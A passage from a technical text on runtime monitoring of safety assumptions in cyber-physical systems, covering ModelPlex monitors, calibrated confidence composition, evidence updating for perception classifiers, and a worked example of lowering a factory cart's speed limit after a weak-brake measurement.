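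Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. It holds at most m litres and currently contains x. A controller measures the level at least every ε seconds and chooses a flow f in litres per second, which is negative when the tank drains. The controller may choose any flow with −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, so the tank cannot overflow before the next measurement. The derivation has three steps:

1. Write down the statement that some run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the new ones.
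2. Let a theorem prover simplify this statement. It cannot prove it outright, because many pairs of measurements fit no run of the model.
3. Collect the arithmetic conditions that remain unproved. They form the runtime check.

With a plus sign for the new values and t⁺ for the time since the last measurement, the check for the tank is:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε

x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

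Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 9.8 litres and ε is 0.5 s. The controller may let in at most 0.4 litres per second. If it sets the inflow to 0.4 and the level after half a second is 9.9 litres instead of 10, the first condition holds because the inflow was within the limit, but the second fails, and the tank may be leaking. When all the conditions hold, the step fits the model and the safety theorem covers it.

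ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. A controller monitor tests a command before it reaches the actuators, as the cart's gate does. A model monitor compares successive measurements, as in the leak example. A prediction monitor tests whether a command would keep the machine safe until the next check even if the physics deviated from the model by a stated amount. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex's wider scope as its main difference from Simplex, since its monitors come with a proof of their own correctness and check the whole model, including its physics.

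The second condition above is too strict for a real tank, since no sensor returns exactly the predicted level. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add sensor error, clock drift and disturbances to the model, because a monitor for the exact version would keep triggering the fallback. They also need a limit on how far the real machine can deviate from the model between measurements, since no monitor can guarantee safety without one. ModelPlex thus replaces the assumption that the model is exact with a weaker assumption about the size of its error.

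Detecting a violation does not always leave time to correct it. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that a program can stop after an error and try something else, but a moving machine cannot go back in time. They prove that a fallback can replace a bad command before it takes effect. But when the physics departs from the model, the monitor can detect the departure only from its effects. Their theorem for that case guarantees recovery if the fallback acts from the start of the violation, before any measurement can reveal it.

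In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) turned a proved model and its monitors into machine code and ran it on a small robot that must stop before it reaches an obstacle. The robot may choose a speed up to V only if its distance d from the obstacle is at least εV, and otherwise it must stop. One monitor checks each new speed against this rule, and another checks that the sensed motion fits the speed limit. If a command fails its check, the code switches to a proved fallback. If the motion violates the physical model, the code only signals an error, because the proof of the fallback depends on that model.

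Bohrer and colleagues list working brakes among their assumptions about the robot. Their model also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, which is reasonable for a robot that drives slowly relative to its braking power. A speed rule based on this assumption would not be safe for the cart. With V = 2 m/s and ε = 0.2 s, it would permit full speed 0.4 m from an obstacle, but the cart needs up to 1.4 m to stop.

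### Assumptions whose failure predicts harm

ModelPlex monitors return a yes-or-no result. For assumptions that a machine can only infer, a probability may be more useful. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents an early method for combining such probabilities into a single measure of confidence that the safety proof still applies.

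They require an assumption to be sufficient and safety-relevant. An assumption is sufficient if verification of the model succeeds under it, as it does for the cart under A1 to A5 together. It is safety-relevant up to a bound e if at most a fraction e of the model's runs that violate it are safe. When e is small, a violation usually leads to harm, so a safety-relevant assumption is a numerical version of a harm-relevant one.

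The model needs the same property. Suppose that at most a share e₁ of the real machine's runs that the model cannot produce are safe, and that the assumption is sufficient and safety-relevant up to e₂. Then

P(safe | the run does not fit the model under its assumptions) ≤ e₁ + e₂

A run can fail to fit because the model cannot produce it, or because the model can produce it but the assumption excludes it. The bounds e₁ and e₂ cover these two cases. If e₁ is 0.05 and e₂ is 0.10, a machine whose assumptions have failed has at most a 15% chance of remaining safe, so an accurate alarm is a strong warning.

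A cautious proof makes alarms less informative. The slightly worn brake discussed earlier usually still stops the cart in time, so e₂ is close to 1 and the theorem gives almost no information. Engineers can make alarms more informative by proving safety for a wider range of conditions, so that fewer safe runs count as violations, but this makes verification harder.

### Calibration and the product rule

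A confidence monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds, given the measurements so far. It is calibrated if its estimates match the observed frequencies, so that the assumption holds 80% of the times the monitor estimates 0.8. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the estimated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

Raw monitors are often overconfident. Ruchkin and colleagues correct them with Platt scaling, which converts an output m into

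m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c × log(m/(1 − m)) + d))

They choose c and d to fit recorded cases in which they know whether the assumption held. With c = −1 and d = 0, the output stays the same. With c = −0.5 and d = 0, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75.

If a proof needs two assumptions, the simplest way to combine their confidences is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The product is exact if both monitors are perfectly calibrated and the assumptions are independent. The error bound for the product allows for imperfect calibration but still requires a form of independence, in which knowing whether one assumption holds gives no information about the other once the combined confidence is known. Ruchkin and colleagues proved the bound only for two assumptions, and the cart has five assumptions.

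They describe independence as a cautious assumption unless the two assumptions can fail from a shared cause. This caveat seems backwards for assumptions that must both hold. If confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 are accurate, the chance that both hold ranges from 0.7, if they never fail together, to 0.8, if their failures overlap as much as possible. A shared cause moves the chance up towards 0.8, so the 0.72 given by independence is too low, which is the safe direction.

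Redundancy reverses this. If either of two sensors is enough, assuming independence gives a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, but a shared cause of failure can reduce the true probability to 0.9. A cause that misleads both monitors is worse, because the estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 are then wrong.

If an assumption is sufficient for safety, the machine is safe whenever the assumption holds, so safety is at least as likely as the assumption. If a monitor's estimate never overstates the probability of the assumption by more than e, the same estimate therefore never overstates the probability of safety by more than e. This result needs no assumption about what happens after a violation.

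### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated machines with neural-network controllers. The first, a standard test case called the mountain car, is an underpowered car that has to roll back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. A run counted as safe if the car reached the top within 110 steps. One assumption covered the car's starting position and sensor noise, and the other the steepness of the hill and the rest of the model. In about half of the 2,002 runs, the hill was steeper than assumed.

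The second machine was an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and must stay 10 to 50 m from it. One assumption concerned its position and heading, and the other required its motion to fit the model. In a third of the 194 runs, a fin could jam and limit how sharply the vehicle turned.

| | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, first monitor | 0.285 | 0.111 |
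| Calibration error, second monitor | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Calibration error, product | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Calibration error, weighted average | 0.223 | 0.188 |
| Calibration error, logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.079 |
| Chance of staying safe after a violation | 18% | 6% |

The errors in the table are for predicting safety, not for predicting whether a monitor's assumption holds. The mountain car's first monitor predicted its own assumption with an error of only 0.021, but it could not detect a steep hill. Combining it with the second monitor roughly halved the error in predicting safety.

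The underwater vehicle improved only from 0.111 to 0.107, much less than the variation between repeated tests (standard deviation 0.03 to 0.04). Logistic regression did better there, but engineers have to fit it to recordings from both monitors together, whereas they can develop the parts of a product separately.

An average error of 0.1 is also far too large for a machine with a target of 1e-7 dangerous failures per hour. Penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration made the product conservative for the underwater vehicle, but raised its average error to 0.310. For the mountain car, the same change barely reduced the worst overstatement, because the second monitor's most confident predictions became less conservative. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidence as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

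### Updating the evidence for a classifier

Later work applies runtime evidence to claims about neural networks. Herd and Heinemann attach a measurement with a threshold to a claim in the assurance case and update confidence in the claim as results arrive. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, these are

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

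Ten successes give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17.

The example is a traffic cone detector that found 95.66% of the cones in design-time tests. In simulation, a frame counted as a failure if the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones, and the system formed a new opinion every ten frames. The update adds this evidence to the old opinion and then, if there were failures, moves some belief into disbelief. When cones hid one another and the detector missed several, confidence fell at once and recovered slowly.

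An ordinary statistical update would change the figure much less. The original test covered 2,440 cones, so ten more misses would lower the measured recall only from 95.7% to 95.3%. The penalty makes the system more responsive, but the resulting figure is no longer an estimate of the miss rate. The method also assumes that the ten-frame windows are independent, and engineers have to tune the thresholds. A larger obstacle for the cart is identifying misses during operation. The simulator provided the position of every cone, but in a factory someone would have to find the missed people by other means, such as reviewing recordings, and the results would usually arrive too late to prevent a collision.

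A single recall figure can hide poor performance in rare conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides the operating conditions into situations and keeps a separate estimate for each. If the system is 80% sure that it is foggy, a miss counts as 0.8 of a failure for fog and 0.2 for the alternative. The paper applies the method to a detector's results on recorded road scenes.

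| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The 25% in the last row is very uncertain because that row includes only 22 people. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates, weighting each by how often its situation occurred, the overall recall was still 65.3%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty as the pooled figure. For the cart, a separate estimate for each aisle could justify keeping to 0.5 m/s wherever there is little evidence of how well the classifier performs.

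The method never discounts old evidence, so a long good record can make a recent decline hard to see. It also covers only situations that someone has defined, and their number grows quickly, since ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 situations. If the system mistakes fog for clear weather, it adds the evidence to the estimate for clear weather.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) choose the relevant conditions more systematically. For a self-parking car, they use hazard analysis and fault trees to find conditions that could make its object detector fail, such as rain, fog or poor lighting. A Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, combines these conditions with the quality of the training data and the detector's own uncertainty. During a drive, the system enters the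 current weather and speed into the network and calculates a new confidence value.

The demonstration in the CARLA driving simulator included no figures for how well the confidence predicted mistakes. Experts supply the initial probabilities, which simulation data can refine. The operating limits that the tool learned from simulation also need checking, because two of the published rules conflict. One excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while the other accepts speeds above 56.64 km/h in some of the same conditions.

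### One alarm on the cart

Suppose the cart uses its brake for routine stops, so every stop is also a measurement. During one stop with a full load, its speed falls from 2.0 to 1.15 m/s in half a second of full braking. The deceleration is 0.85/0.5 = 1.7 m/s², below the 2 m/s² in A4. The stop distance at full speed has therefore risen to

D = 0.4 + 2²/(2 × 1.7) + 0.1 ≈ 1.68 m

The gate's threshold is still 1.5 m. To make the stop distance fit again, the gate can lower the speed limit to the value of v that satisfies

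0.20v + v²/(2 × 1.7) + 0.10 = 1.5

The solution is about 1.868 m/s, which the gate should round down to 1.86 because at 1.87 the stop distance is slightly above 1.5 m. The cart is stationary when the measurement ends, so the new limit can apply before it moves again. The induction behind the stop proof works for any speed and braking that keep D within 1.5 m, so the guarantee holds again with the new numbers.

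Engineers can calculate a short table of speed limits in advance and check every entry, so the gate doesn't have to solve the equation itself. The limit would be 1.77 m/s for braking of 1.5 m/s², for example, and 1.48 m/s for 1.0 m/s². They should also allow for measurement error. If the measured braking value can be 0.1 m/s² too high, the gate has to treat a reading of 1.7 m/s² as 1.6 m/s² and limit the speed to 1.82 m/s.

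As in the brake tests, a light load can hide a weak brake. An empty cart that brakes at 1.7 m/s² would brake at only 0.68 m/s² with a full load, so the correct speed limit would be 1.25 m/s. The monitor therefore needs the load as an input, or the gate has to set the limit as if the cart had been empty when its braking was measured.

A table of speed limits works only while the equations of motion still describe the cart. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes a more general response, in which the system changes the equations, the control software and the safety proof together. For a factory cart, it is simpler to take it out of service when its measurements fit no entry in the table.

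The gate should use the measurements only to lower the limit. The empty cart brakes at 5 m/s², so it could drive at 2.87 m/s and still stop within 1.5 m, but if the gate raised the limit to allow this, a wrong measurement could cause a collision and the proof would depend on the monitor.

### Monitors that fail with the part they watch

If the monitor calculates braking from wheel speed, it fails on an oily floor. When the wheels lock, their speed drops to zero almost at once while the cart keeps sliding, so the monitor records hard braking when the cart is braking poorly. The slow shared clock described earlier also makes the monitor overestimate braking, because it measures half the true braking time and records a deceleration of 1 m/s² as 2 m/s². An accelerometer or range readings from a fixed wall would help with locked wheels, but the slow clock problem requires a second clock.

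An alarm can also be correct but too late. The cart's weak braking happened to appear first in a routine stop. If the first weak stop had been an emergency at 2 m/s, the cart could have hit the obstacle at about 0.8 m/s, and lowering the speed limit afterwards would have helped only in later stops. Methods that collect evidence over time are even slower. At 20 frames per second, a ten-frame window takes half a second, during which the cart travels 1 m at 2 m/s. Such methods suit gradual changes, such as wear or poor lighting, and the designer has to leave enough margin for the time before the alarm.

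False alarms are the opposite problem. Suppose the cart makes 20 stops an hour for 4,000 hours a year, and one measurement in a thousand is wrongly low. That gives 80 false alarms a year. At the earlier rate of 1e-6 per hour, a hidden brake failure occurs on one cart about once in 250 years. Staff who find a healthy brake after every alarm will eventually disable the monitor.

Herd and Heinemann suggest responding only when a drop in confidence persists. If the gate requires three low measurements in a row, and the errors are independent, the cart has less than one false alarm in 10,000 years. The two extra stops take about six minutes. If an emergency stop occurs once every 100 hours, the chance that one falls within those minutes is about one in a thousand. Repetition does not remove every false alarm, because a badly calibrated speed sensor would give three wrong readings as easily as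 one.

The same delay would be unacceptable for A3. When a "permit" expires, the brake controller has to act at once, because at full speed the cart may already be 1.4 m from someone. A false alarm that lowers the limit to 1.86 m/s adds about 7% to the time of a trip at full speed, so staff have much less reason to disable the monitor than if false alarms stopped the cart in the aisle. The gate can apply that limit automatically and keep it until a technician has tested the brake with a full load.
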